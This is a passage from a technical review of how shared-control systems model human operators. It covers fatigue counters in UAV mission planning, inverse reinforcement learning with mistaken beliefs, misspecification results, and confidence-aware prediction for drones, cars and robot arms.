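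The counter makes the operator's decline part of the model, so the controller can plan for it. Without the counter, tiring would be a behaviour shift, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The controller could allow a third attempt once the operator has passed the threshold, which raises the probability of a good image to 1 − 0.405³ = 0.934. If a third attempt is too dangerous, the flight plan could visit the most important waypoints first. The controller doesn't need a record of the flight so far, because the current state includes the counter.

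The counter accounts only for fatigue that sets in when expected. If an operator who slept badly tires after five images instead of ten, the controller will allow two attempts per waypoint during the next five images when it should allow three. The probability of success at these waypoints is then 0.836, not the 0.978 predicted by the model. A designer can guard against this by assuming an early threshold, but operators who are still fresh will then make some unnecessary third attempts.

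The strategy fitted in the AMASE study uses individual data but leaves out fatigue, which the hand-built model includes with hardly any individual data. The fitted strategy could also include a counter of images or commands, and a threshold of ten would increase its states from 15,625 to about 172,000. But adding a feature that marks the operator as tired would do little, because its value is the same whichever way the operator steers next. IRL would need separate weights for rested and tired operators to capture, for example, a tired operator paying less attention to the distance from enemy aircraft, and the log would have to cover both conditions.

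### Leaving some of the operator's choices open

The probabilities of an operator choosing each road are hard to obtain, and an operator may also have to redirect the aircraft for unforeseen reasons. Feng and colleagues therefore built a second version in which the operator may choose any road at a checkpoint and any angle at a waypoint. This turns the MDP into a two-player game, in which image quality remains a matter of chance. Solving the game gives the aircraft the plan that works best against the least helpful operator. The result holds whatever the operator chooses, and Feng and colleagues do not assume that operators are hostile.

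If the operator had complete freedom, the result would often be useless, because the operator could send the aircraft round the same three waypoints for ever. Feng and colleagues therefore add a delegation probability, which is the probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the aircraft. It does not depend on a particular map, and trainers could measure it by counting how often someone delegates in practice flights. The more often the operator delegates, the shorter the expected mission. With no delegation, it takes about 3,500 time units, compared with about 400 in the MDP for the operator with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8.

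A designer can also restrict the probabilities without fixing them. At a checkpoint with three roads, the possible ways to divide the probability form a triangle, and each corner represents always taking the same road. Data from training flights might justify using a smaller triangle inside it, which Feng and colleagues call an admissible operating region. The guarantee holds as long as the operator's behaviour stays within that region. The calculation also shows which corner limits the mission's performance, so researchers can focus on checking whether operators ever behave that way.

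People also make mistakes when they build models by hand. In the code for the game on PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* page, an operator who is both tired and under high workload always produces a good image, because both possible outcomes lead to the state "good". The MDP on the same page handles this case correctly. With a discount factor of 0.7, the error raises the tired operator's average accuracy from 59.5 to 81.5 per cent, which removes almost all the effect of fatigue. It is unclear whether the published results come from this version of the code. A model checker does not detect this kind of error, because the model is valid even though it differs from the one its designers intended.

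### Uncertain preferences and newer operator models

To choose a compromise between speed and risk, the operator must say how much each matters. People find it hard to express this in numbers, and their answers depend on how they are asked. Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) therefore replace each weight with a range in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*. If the weight for time is between 0.2 and 0.7, the weight for risk is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the two must add up to 1, the possible pairs run from 0.2 for time and 0.8 for risk to 0.5 for each.

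Their method computes the best plan at each end of this range and records the value each plan achieves on every objective. It then searches for a controller that allows as many actions as possible in each state while keeping every objective between those values. If one action becomes impossible during the mission, another permitted one may still be available. However, the method checks each objective separately. In their example of a rescue robot, one plan covers a distance of 6.66 with a risk of 1.12, and the other covers a distance of 8.89 with no risk. A route with a distance of 8.89 and a risk of 1.12 would also pass, although nobody with preferences in this range would choose it.

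Chen and colleagues tested the method on a 28,401-state version of Feng and colleagues' aircraft model. Only one state had more than one permitted action when the range of preferences was narrow, compared with 1,496 states when it was very wide. Tracking the operator's fatigue adds many states to the model. In this version, fatigue sets in after 500 images, according to the model's code on the PRISM website. Raising this threshold to 1,000 adds 28,500 states, or 57 for each additional image. Even the largest version, with 113,901 states, took less than 45 seconds to solve.

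The researchers also asked 100 people online to judge routes for a robot on a grid map. Participants preferred routes based on their own stated preferences to arbitrary ones 63 per cent of the time. In 71 per cent of comparisons, they found a plan with several permitted routes more informative than a single route, but they did not clearly like it better. None of them operated an aircraft. The ranges in this method also describe what people want from a mission, but the safety calculation depends on what they do during it, and an operator who ranks safety above speed may still misread an image after four hours.

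More recent research tries to measure fatigue during the flight instead of predicting it from a counter. DRONELIFE, a trade publication, describes a 2025 framework that assesses the operator's condition from physiological signals, with measures under study including heart rate, eye movements and skin conductance. It also describes a November 2025 study in which the system shifts tasks between operator and automation during the mission. Measurements like these could correct the counter for an operator who tires early. But as DRONELIFE describes them, neither study uses logs from real missions to estimate action probabilities, such as how often a particular operator, when tired, picks the road through the restricted zone. The safety calculation would need those estimates.

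## A lander game in which players misjudge the controls

Many real mistakes are systematic. Someone who has just switched to a car with sharper brakes will stop too early at every junction until they get used to the pedal. The wheelchair and aircraft models, however, treat an operator's mistakes largely as chance. Their noisily rational operator usually picks the best action and sometimes a worse one, and a slip at one step does not help predict the next.

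Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) suggest in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that an operator who makes mistakes of this kind may be choosing sensibly, but with a wrong idea of what the controls do. They cite a classic psychology study in which people's judgements about moving projectiles were closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. This is because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, and a pilot who does so will brake too late on every approach.

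### Two presses instead of four

Suppose an operator wants to move a robot four cells down a corridor and enters all the button presses before it starts moving. Each press moves the robot one cell, but the operator believes it moves two. The operator therefore presses twice, and the robot stops two cells short.

An IRL program that assumes correct beliefs will infer a goal two cells away. Suppose the value of a trip falls by 1 for every cell between the robot's final position and the goal, and up to six presses are allowed. The noisily rational model then makes two presses e², or 7.4, times as likely for a goal two cells away as for one four cells away. If both goals were considered equally likely beforehand, the program assigns the wrong one a probability of 88 per cent. After five identical trips, the odds against the true goal are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Recording more trips would average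 out random slips but not this error, because every trip repeats the same mistake.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference with and without the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality. Always assuming that the person was noisily rational harmed inference far more than the kind of irrationality did when the program had the correct model. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid can see only the nearer of two rewards and walks to it. A noisily rational person would do that only if the nearer reward was worth nearly as much as the other, so a program that assumes noisy rationality infers that it was, although the person never considered the other reward.

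### Inferring what the operator believes

IRL normally takes the system's movements as known and searches for the reward. Reddy and colleagues do the reverse. They give people tasks with known goals and search for the rules of movement under which the recorded commands would make sense. The soft Bellman equations stay almost the same, but the operator's believed probabilities B replace the real ones:

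Q(s, a) = Σ B(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)), summed over the possible next states s′.

R is the known reward, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program adjusts B until the recorded commands are as probable as possible. For large problems, it approximates Q with a neural network and adds a penalty wherever Q violates the equation.

In the corridor example, researchers would ask the operator to move the robot to marked cells at distances four and six. Two presses for the first and three for the second would fit the belief that each press moves the robot two cells. One known goal would not be enough to identify the belief, because two presses for a goal at distance four also fit the belief that any command leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several goals. They also try assuming that operators can expect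 only results that some action could really produce.

Once the program has estimated B, the controller looks up where the operator expected a command to lead and takes the action whose real result is closest. In the corridor, it moves the robot two cells per press. The controller translates every command instead of averaging it with its own plan, so it needs neither the operator's goal nor an operator weight.

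Reddy and colleagues first tested this on simulated users, whose beliefs they knew. In one simulation, on a 7 × 7 grid, the users had mixed up the direction buttons. The program recovered the mix-up more easily when it was the same everywhere than when it differed from cell to cell. In another, the user believed that the keys set an object's speed when they actually set its acceleration, and the program recovered this belief correctly. Standard IRL failed to learn accurate rewards from users with mixed-up buttons, but succeeded when given the learned beliefs. A program that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

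### Twelve players and a lunar lander

In the game Lunar Lander, the player must land a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Twelve people (average age 24) practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. The flags could be in nine places. The program drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and looked for the mixture that best explained the players' commands.

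The best explanation was that players assumed the game ran more slowly than it did, with weaker forces and more time for the spacecraft. This fits how they played, since they seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and players took 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which helped them stabilise it. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

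| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Players apparently felt that the unassisted game registered their key presses but did not do what they meant. Even with assistance, the average answer to "I didn't crash" stayed below the neutral 4, so the corrected game was still unsafe.

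The study does not show how much of the improvement came from correcting players' beliefs. A slower spacecraft is easier for anyone to land, and the study had no third condition in which the game simply ran more slowly.

The study also provides little evidence about individual misconceptions. Because some people played the assisted rounds first, the program assisted each player with a model fitted to earlier players' unassisted rounds. Reddy and colleagues then fitted a model to that player's own unassisted rounds and confirmed that the two models were the same. The players therefore shared one mistake, which a designer can correct for everyone, but the study doesn't show whether the method would find a mistake that only one person makes. In tasks with continuous movement, the model of the user's believed physics had at most seven adjustable parameters, and Reddy and colleagues expect that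 more would require better ways of ruling out false explanations.

The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed. The researchers consider this reasonable for people who have had some practice but still find a system unintuitive. But if the corridor operator learns the true step length on an uncorrected robot and then presses four times on the corrected one, the robot will travel eight cells, an error caused by the correction.

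### Errors that persist

A designer who has the right error rate can still get the crash probability wrong if some operators make a mistake persistently. Suppose a crash requires two errors in a row, and operators err 10 per cent of the time on average. If errors are independent slips, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If one operator in ten always errs and the others never do, the crash probability is 10 per cent. The error rate in the pooled logs is the same in both cases.

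For cases in between, let q be an operator's own error rate and assume that each operator's errors are otherwise independent. Then

crash probability = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

If one operator in ten always errs and the rest never do, the variance in error rate between operators is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the chance of two errors in a row is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Persistence lowers the risk if a single error in two steps is enough for a crash, because independent errors then cause a crash 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the time and persistent ones 10 per cent. Fitting a separate strategy to each person, as the wheelchair papers do, removes the differences between people but not those between one person's good and bad days.

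Persistence also makes errors easier to predict. Suppose one operator in ten always errs and the rest err one time in twenty. Before a designer has seen a particular operator act, the probability of an error is 0.145. After one error, the probability that the operator always errs is 0.1/0.145 = 0.69, and the probability of another error rises to 0.71. After two errors in a row, the probability of another is 0.98. A model with a single randomised strategy for everyone would still predict an error with probability 0.145.

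Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, build a human model on this reasoning. Their example is a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes the same detour four days running. If the goal is known, the noisily rational model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, whereas theirs predicts the detour. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the noisily rational formula to whole strategies instead of single actions:

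probability of a strategy ∝ exp(β · expected total reward of the strategy).

Here β measures how consistently the person chooses well. The person draws a strategy once and keeps to it, so each action gives an observer evidence about which strategy the person drew.

There are far too many strategies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a strategy, and they reward it for producing strategies that are successful and varied. They then simulate 50,000 of these strategies and train a second network to predict the next action from earlier actions. This requires no data from people if the reward is known.

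They tested the predictions on recordings of real pairs playing Overcooked, a game where two players cook and deliver soup. The recordings covered three kitchens and lasted about three minutes each. The noisily rational model predicted actions no more accurately than chance, while the new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens. However, according to an appendix, most of the recorded actions were standing still, so a model can score well by predicting that. With these actions left out, the noisily rational model does better, though still worse than the other two.

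Laidlaw and Dragan also used the models to train software partners for the game. Partners trained with the new model did consistently better than those trained with the noisily rational one, but they played only with a simulated human. Giving the partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train. Most of the benefit may also have come from practising with many kinds of player rather than from adapting to the current one.

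This model still has trouble with badly mistaken people, because a strategy's initial probability falls exponentially as its expected reward falls. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that it may do poorly when someone is very far from optimal, as a lander player who crashes in most rounds may be. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change to the noisily rational model by letting β vary from state to state. This could describe a player who chooses less reliably near the ground, but the errors would still be independent of one another, and the best action would still be the most likely one for any positive β.

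### What commands reveal if the human model is wrong

Reddy and colleagues could infer beliefs because they knew the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices alone do not determine both beliefs and goals. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour, including the person's mistakes. Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. In the corridor, two presses fit a goal at distance two with correct beliefs, a goal at distance four with a believed step of two, and a goal at distance six with a believed step of three. The two presses also fit someone who wants the opposite and always does the worst thing by their own standards.

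This problem is harder to resolve than the ambiguity between the short route and the window in the wheelchair room, which a few well-chosen trips would resolve. Watching an irrational person in more situations does not necessarily help.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that some empty explanations are about as short as possible. One is that the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless, and another is that the person wants to do exactly what they are doing and succeeds perfectly. Reversing both the reward and the planner of any explanation adds very little length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that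 a realistic explanation is longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength.

They conclude that a program needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, and that no amount of observation can supply them. For example, the lander study assumes that players who crash were trying to land between the flags. Few people would dispute this assumption, but it does not come from the log.

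In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how wrong a particular model of a human can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. The answer depends on whether the reward must rank all strategies correctly or only identify the best ones.

| Assumed model | Tolerated errors if only the best strategies matter | Tolerated errors if the whole ranking matters |
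|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, as long as every action is possible and the best ones are the likeliest | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how actions move the system. Standard IRL would make such a wrong assumption about the lander players, because it would assume that they plan with the game's real physics when they actually plan with a slower version.

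These results require the inferred reward to have exactly the same best strategies or ranking of strategies as the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct model of the movements does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all strategies alike. However small the error in the assumed movements or discount factor, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to lie within 0.5 of the true one, and two rewards 0.5 apart have almost nothing in common.

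Players who behave almost identically can also want very different things. Suppose two noisily rational players each choose between two landing sites. A player who values the left site 0.01 more than the right picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but by the sample-size formula from the wheelchair study, it would take about 424,000 choices to tell either player from a coin flip with 99 per cent confidence.

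These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards, for example to those with few features, may exclude the bad cases, provided the true reward is still included.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure a human model's error by its divergence from the person's real action probabilities, which is zero if the two agree. The discouraging result is that, for continuous actions such as a steering angle, they can construct a person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small but whose inferred reward is far off. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions recorded in the log, and they consider such a person unlikely in practice.

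Their encouraging result holds if the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward's weights, curves downwards at least as strongly as some constant c. Then

expected squared error of the weights ≤ (2/c) · average divergence.

With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08, and halving the divergence halves this limit. The condition roughly means that if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further will not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. In their experiments on grids and Lunar Lander, which used both simulated biases and data from real players, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

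Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and that similar weights can represent opposite preferences. The weights of the two landing-site players, for example, differ by only 0.02. Hong and colleagues also don't establish how often their condition holds. Their result gives a reason to keep improving human models, but it guarantees little when a model is badly wrong. If a player misjudges the speed of the whole game, the divergence may be large, which makes the limit on the error large too.

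### Predicting commands needs less than finding goals

Much of this theory has limited relevance to shared control because the crash probability depends only on what operators do, as in the wheelchair room. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so their impossibility result does not affect prediction in that setting. In the corridor, the program with the wrong goal correctly predicts two presses and a stop after two cells. If there is an obstacle in the third cell, it also correctly predicts that the robot won't hit it.

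The prediction fails when the controls change. Suppose engineers double the step length, so that each press moves the robot two cells. The program plans afresh from the inferred goal, which is two cells away, and predicts one press. But the operator presses twice, as before, and the robot runs into the obstacle. A designer who had used the recorded command probabilities instead would have predicted the collision, at least until the operator noticed the change.

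Prediction also requires a model that can reproduce the mistakes. Skalse and Abate observe that any strategy that gives every action a positive probability is noisily rational for some reward, but this holds only if the reward can take any value for each state and action. The wheelchair method restricts the reward to a weighted sum of a few features. If no choice of weights fits a user who brakes too late everywhere, the method will predict the wrong commands even in the room where the designer recorded the user's commands.

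Testing the model on commands left out of the fit can reveal this, and a system can also check the fit while running. Either check should compare sequences of commands as well as their frequencies. In the example with two successive errors, a model with independent errors matches the 10 per cent error rate but underestimates the crash probability by a factor of ten.

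## A drone near pedestrians that checks whether its model still fits

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that continually runs such a check as it crosses a room where a person is walking. Its software predicts the person's next steps, compares them with the steps the person takes, and makes its predictions less certain when the two differ.

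The pedestrians in this case don't steer the drone, and nothing blends their movements with a controller's. The case is still relevant to shared control because the same noisily rational model describes both pedestrians and operators, such as wheelchair users, and it can stop fitting either.

### Confidence as a number in the choice rule

The model assumes that the person wants to reach a known place by the most direct way. The value Q of a step is therefore minus the length of the step and minus the distance that remains after it. The probability of step u from position x is

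exp(β · Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u′)), summed over all possible steps u′.

As before, a larger β makes the best step more likely, and at β = 0 every direction is equally likely. Fisac and colleagues call β model confidence and use it to measure how well the model explains the person, rather than how well the person chooses. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but if the spill is missing from the drone's map, the detour is improbable under the model unless β is low.

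The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each observed step, it multiplies each value's probability by the probability of that step under the corresponding β, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a pedestrian can either walk on towards the goal or turn aside, the values of the two differ by 1, and the software considers only confidence 3 and confidence 0. At confidence 3, she turns aside with probability 1/(e³ + 1), or 4.7 per cent. At confidence 0, she does so with probability 50 per cent. The software starts with 90 per cent on confidence 3 and 10 per cent on confidence 0. If she turns aside, the probability of confidence 0 becomes

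0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.047) = 0.54.

A second turn raises it to about 92 per cent. The last column below shows the predicted probability that she turns aside at both of the next two steps, which in this example would take her into the drone's path.

| Observed so far | Probability of confidence 0 | Next step is a turn | Next two steps are turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 9% | 2.7% |
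| One turn | 54% | 29% | 14% |
| Two turns | 92% | 47% | 23% |
| Two steps towards the goal | 3% | 6% | 0.96% |

Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point on a flight path where the predicted probability of a collision is above 1 per cent. In the example, it would reject this path at first, allow it after the pedestrian took two steps towards the goal, and reject it again after she turned once. A drone with its confidence fixed at 3 would always calculate the probability of two turns as 0.2 per cent, which is below the limit, so it would fly the path however often she had just turned.

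A long uneventful walk can make the software slow to react. After 20 steps towards the goal, it would take seven turns in a row to bring the probability of confidence 0 above 50 per cent. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so older steps count for less. They don't say how far. If the software moved the probabilities 5 per cent of the way to equality each time, the probability of confidence 0 would never fall much below 5 per cent, and two turns would raise it to 86 per cent. But the predicted probability of two turns would never fall below about 1.5 per cent, so the drone could never use the path.

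The choice of candidate confidence values also matters. A person who turns aside at one step in five does so four times as often as a confidence of 3 predicts, but over a long walk the evidence still favours 3 over 0. A value of about 1.4 would fit this person, which is a reason to keep ten values instead of two.

### What the 1 per cent limit covers

The drone may stray from its planned path because of wind or the limits of its motors. FaSTrack, an earlier method, computes the largest possible deviation, and the planner adds it to a 0.3 m collision square around the person. The planner therefore allows for the worst case in the drone's movement but uses probabilities for the person's.

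The 1 per cent limit applies to each moment separately. A path with a 0.9 per cent collision probability at each of ten moments would pass, although the probability of a collision somewhere along it could be anything from 0.9 to 9 per cent. Fisac and colleagues concede that their approximation tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on the drone replanning before a collision. The limit is therefore a rule for choosing paths and doesn't bound the probability of a crash over a whole flight.

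Wider predictions can also make the drone fly less cautiously. The test area was 3.66 m square. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in it, the probability of the person being in the collision square would be 0.09/13.4, or 0.7 per cent, and the planner would allow the drone to fly anywhere. The allowance for straying raises this figure, but the same problem would occur in a larger room. To make the drone more cautious when confidence is low, the planner needs a separate rule, such as a minimum distance.

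### Forty-eight recorded walks

Sixteen people each walked through three set-ups, which gave 48 recordings. Fisac and colleagues replayed these while a simulated drone flew to its target at up to 0.25 m/s, about a quarter of walking speed. They compared the adaptive method with two others that kept the drone's confidence fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

In the first set-up, people walked straight to a known goal, and all three drones performed about equally well. In the second, people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed drones came closer to the person. It also reached its target sooner. In the third, people visited two known goals and then returned to the start, which the model did not include as a goal. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several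 seconds faster.

The drone with a fixed confidence of 0.05 came closer to people than the adaptive one, even though it should have been the most cautious. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this, but the thin spread of probability described above may be part of the reason.

They also flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadcopter, around a walking person, but report no measurements from that demonstration. The model assumes that people ignore the drone, and the replayed tests could not check this because nobody in them could react to it.

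Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran a version of the method on a graphics processor with a wheeled robot and up to five people. It produced about 125 predictions per second for one person, and 11 per second for five people in the full experiment. The robot drove at up to 1.1 m/s in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 m. With several people present, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, so the team ruled out fast movement for anyone standing still. They also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and a mismatch between the model and people. People often changed their behaviour in response to the robot, and neither this model nor the drone's accounts for that.

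### How long detection takes

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, worked out how quickly such software can detect that its model is wrong. They treated the learning rule as a system to be controlled, in which the state is the current estimate and each human action changes it. Standard methods from control theory then give the shortest and longest times that a sequence of actions could take to bring the estimate to a chosen value.

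One example is a bookshop in which the model expects a person to walk to the door. The software initially assigns equal probability to two candidate values, β = 0 and β = 1, and observes the person every 0.45 seconds. Even if the person does whatever reveals the error fastest, the software needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to reach 90 per cent certainty that the model doesn't fit. That is two to six observations, during which a person walking at 0.6 m/s covers between 0.5 and 1.6 m. It takes longer if the software starts with a higher probability that the model fits.

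The slow cases arise in cramped corners, where every step that avoids the shelves is consistent with going either to the door or elsewhere. Near the door, a person going elsewhere can walk away from it. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should stay more cautious around people in cramped places. A wheelchair beside a wall poses the same difficulty, because the few sensible commands there reveal little about where the user is going.

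A robot that commits to a prediction before it has learned enough can crash. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a self-driving car turning left across the path of an oncoming car, which might go straight on or turn. One planner prepared for both possibilities for only 0.33 seconds, then planned only for the more likely one. When it initially treated the two as equally likely, the cars overlapped by 0.76 m on average at their closest. Another planner prepared for both until the computed worst-case learning time had passed, and the average smallest gap was 0.55 m. It also finished 3.4 m from its destination on average, compared with 6.9 m for a planner that prepared for both throughout.

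The worst case can also be the behaviour that misleads the software for longest. In a simulated living room with two possible destinations, a zigzag path hides the true destination longest. The analysis allows only actions that are reasonably likely for someone heading there, so an undecided person could take a similar path without trying to deceive.

A poor starting value slows learning even when people behave normally. In another bookshop example, software that initially assumes a person mainly avoids obstacles takes about 4.7 seconds to learn that the person mainly wants to reach a goal. From a better starting value, it can learn any of the preferences considered in under 2.2 seconds. The shelves again slow learning, because people have to walk round them whatever they prefer.

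### A steady walk to an unknown place

Low confidence means only that the model fits the person's behaviour badly, and that behaviour may still be entirely predictable. In Fisac and colleagues' third set-up, someone returning to the start walks just as purposefully as before, and a model with a third goal would predict the route well.

At β = 0 the model predicts aimless wandering, in which each step is independent of the last. In the two-action example, suppose the pedestrian has turned aside twice because she is heading for an exit the model doesn't include, and she will keep going that way. The software gives her next seven steps in that direction a combined probability of 0.925 × 0.5⁷, or 0.7 per cent, although they are certain. The planner could therefore accept a path through the place she will reach in seven steps, and the mistake would become apparent only as she approached. The lander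 players' errors persisted in the same way. Lowering β makes the modelled person's mistakes more frequent but keeps them independent of one another.

The better remedy is to improve the model. Fisac and colleagues show how to infer β and the goal together, given a list of possible goals, and suggest re-estimating other parts of the model when confidence drops. Neither step helps with a goal missing from the list until someone adds it.

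A model can also fail because it leaves out the machine's influence on the person. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) models drivers who respond to a robot car. The software infers whether the other driver tends to give way or expects the robot to give way, and at the same time estimates how well either description fits.

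A conventional safety monitor takes over when the car is about to enter a situation in which the other driver could make a collision unavoidable. Tian and colleagues' monitor protects only against behaviour that is likely enough under its model of the driver. When confidence in the model drops, nearly all behaviour becomes likely enough, and the monitor again protects against the worst case. The drone's planner has no such fallback, because low confidence only spreads its prediction over more possibilities. The table gives each monitor's override rate, or how often it took control, in 20 simulated roundabout encounters with each kind of driver.

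| Simulated driver | Worst-case monitor | Confidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows it with some errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, keeps steering and speed fixed | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate but kept the driver model, 25 per cent of encounters with the distracted driver ended in a collision. When they kept the estimate but left the driver's response to the robot out of the model, confidence stayed low even for cooperative drivers, and the override rate was 24.7. In this test, the confidence estimate therefore prevented crashes, and modelling the driver's response prevented needless interventions. Twenty encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

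### What low confidence should do in shared control

In a wheelchair, the same check would compare each command with the fitted operator strategy, but the designer must still decide how the chair should respond. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, give the operator more control when confidence falls. Their simulated robot arm has a list of things its user might want, such as reaching for a particular object. For each one, it estimates β from how much longer or costlier the user's path has been than the best path. If β is the estimate for the likeliest intention, the operator weight is

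the smaller of 1 and 1/β.

At β = 4, the user's command has a weight of one quarter. At β = 1 or below, the user has full control. If confidence is low for every known intention, the arm prompts the user for demonstrations, learns the new intention with maximum-entropy IRL and adds it to the list.

Earlier systems often set the weight by the probability of the most likely goal, which can fail badly when the user's real goal is not on the list. Suppose the user's path has probability 0.0001 under one of two known goals and 0.000001 under the other. Neither goal explains the path, but the first gets 99 per cent because the probabilities of the known goals must add up to 1. In Zurek and colleagues' test with a goal missing from the list, the probability of one wrong goal quickly rose to 1, which would have left the user with no control. The confidence estimates stayed low enough to leave the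 user in full control. In their user study, the method outperformed earlier ones for unknown intentions and did well for known ones.

This is a direct test of confidence estimates in shared control, but it measured how well people completed tasks and did not check a limit on the crash probability. Giving a wheelchair user more control could be the wrong response. A user with a new destination needs more control, but one who is tired or has misread the situation may need less. Both give commands that are unlikely under the old model, so β can't be used to distinguish the two cases. As in the five-state example, a shift towards riskier actions is more dangerous when the operator's weight is higher.

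A designer could lower the operator weight only near obstacles and leave the user free to choose the direction elsewhere. The reduced weights would have to satisfy the specification for any operator, because nobody knows at that point how the user is choosing. The strategy can be refitted once the user has made enough trips to supply a new log. A check that needs six observations may also come too late to help on a trip of 14 moves. None of these studies tests lower weights or a refitted strategy against a verified requirement like the wheelchair's.

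Some of the newest systems still rely on probabilities over a fixed list of goals. In Genua, Tabasso and colleagues' *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), the software uses joystick movements and gaze to infer the probabilities of six known goals, and the operator's share of control depends on the entropy of those probabilities. If one goal has 95 per cent and the other five have 1 per cent each, the operator's position command gets a weight of about 0.16. With 20 participants, the method cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61 per cent compared with two earlier methods. However, it assumes that the operator's goal is among the six, so low entropy could hide the problem that Zurek and colleagues found.

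Larger models that recognise many more goals still need checking. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) points out that models that interpret images and language often switch back and forth between top guesses. Even when a model's guesses are accurate, its stated confidence may be poorly calibrated, so that guesses made with 80 per cent confidence are not right 80 per cent of the time.

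### Predicted intent as a trigger for handover

Fan and Kennedy (2025) use predictions of a driver's intentions in *Diffusion-SAFE* to decide when the car should take over. Their predictor is a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible plan remains. It uses the driver's recent actions and the view ahead to produce many possible plans for the next moments. The software calculates where each plan would take the car and begins a handover if the share that leave the track or hit an obstacle exceeds a threshold.

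The software then adds noise to the driver's plan. A second diffusion model, trained on expert driving, removes the noise while steering the result towards safe parts of the track. With little noise, the new plan stays close to the driver's. The noise starts at 30 per cent of the maximum and rises until the expert model has full control. This method avoids the danger of averaging two steering commands. Handovers succeeded 93 per cent of the time in simulation and 87 per cent of the time on a real model race car.

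The trigger depends on accurate predictions. If drivers behave in ways missing from the predictor's training data, all the predicted plans may stay on the track while the driver leaves it. A confidence check like the drone's could compare the predicted plans with what drivers then do, and start the handover earlier when the two differ.

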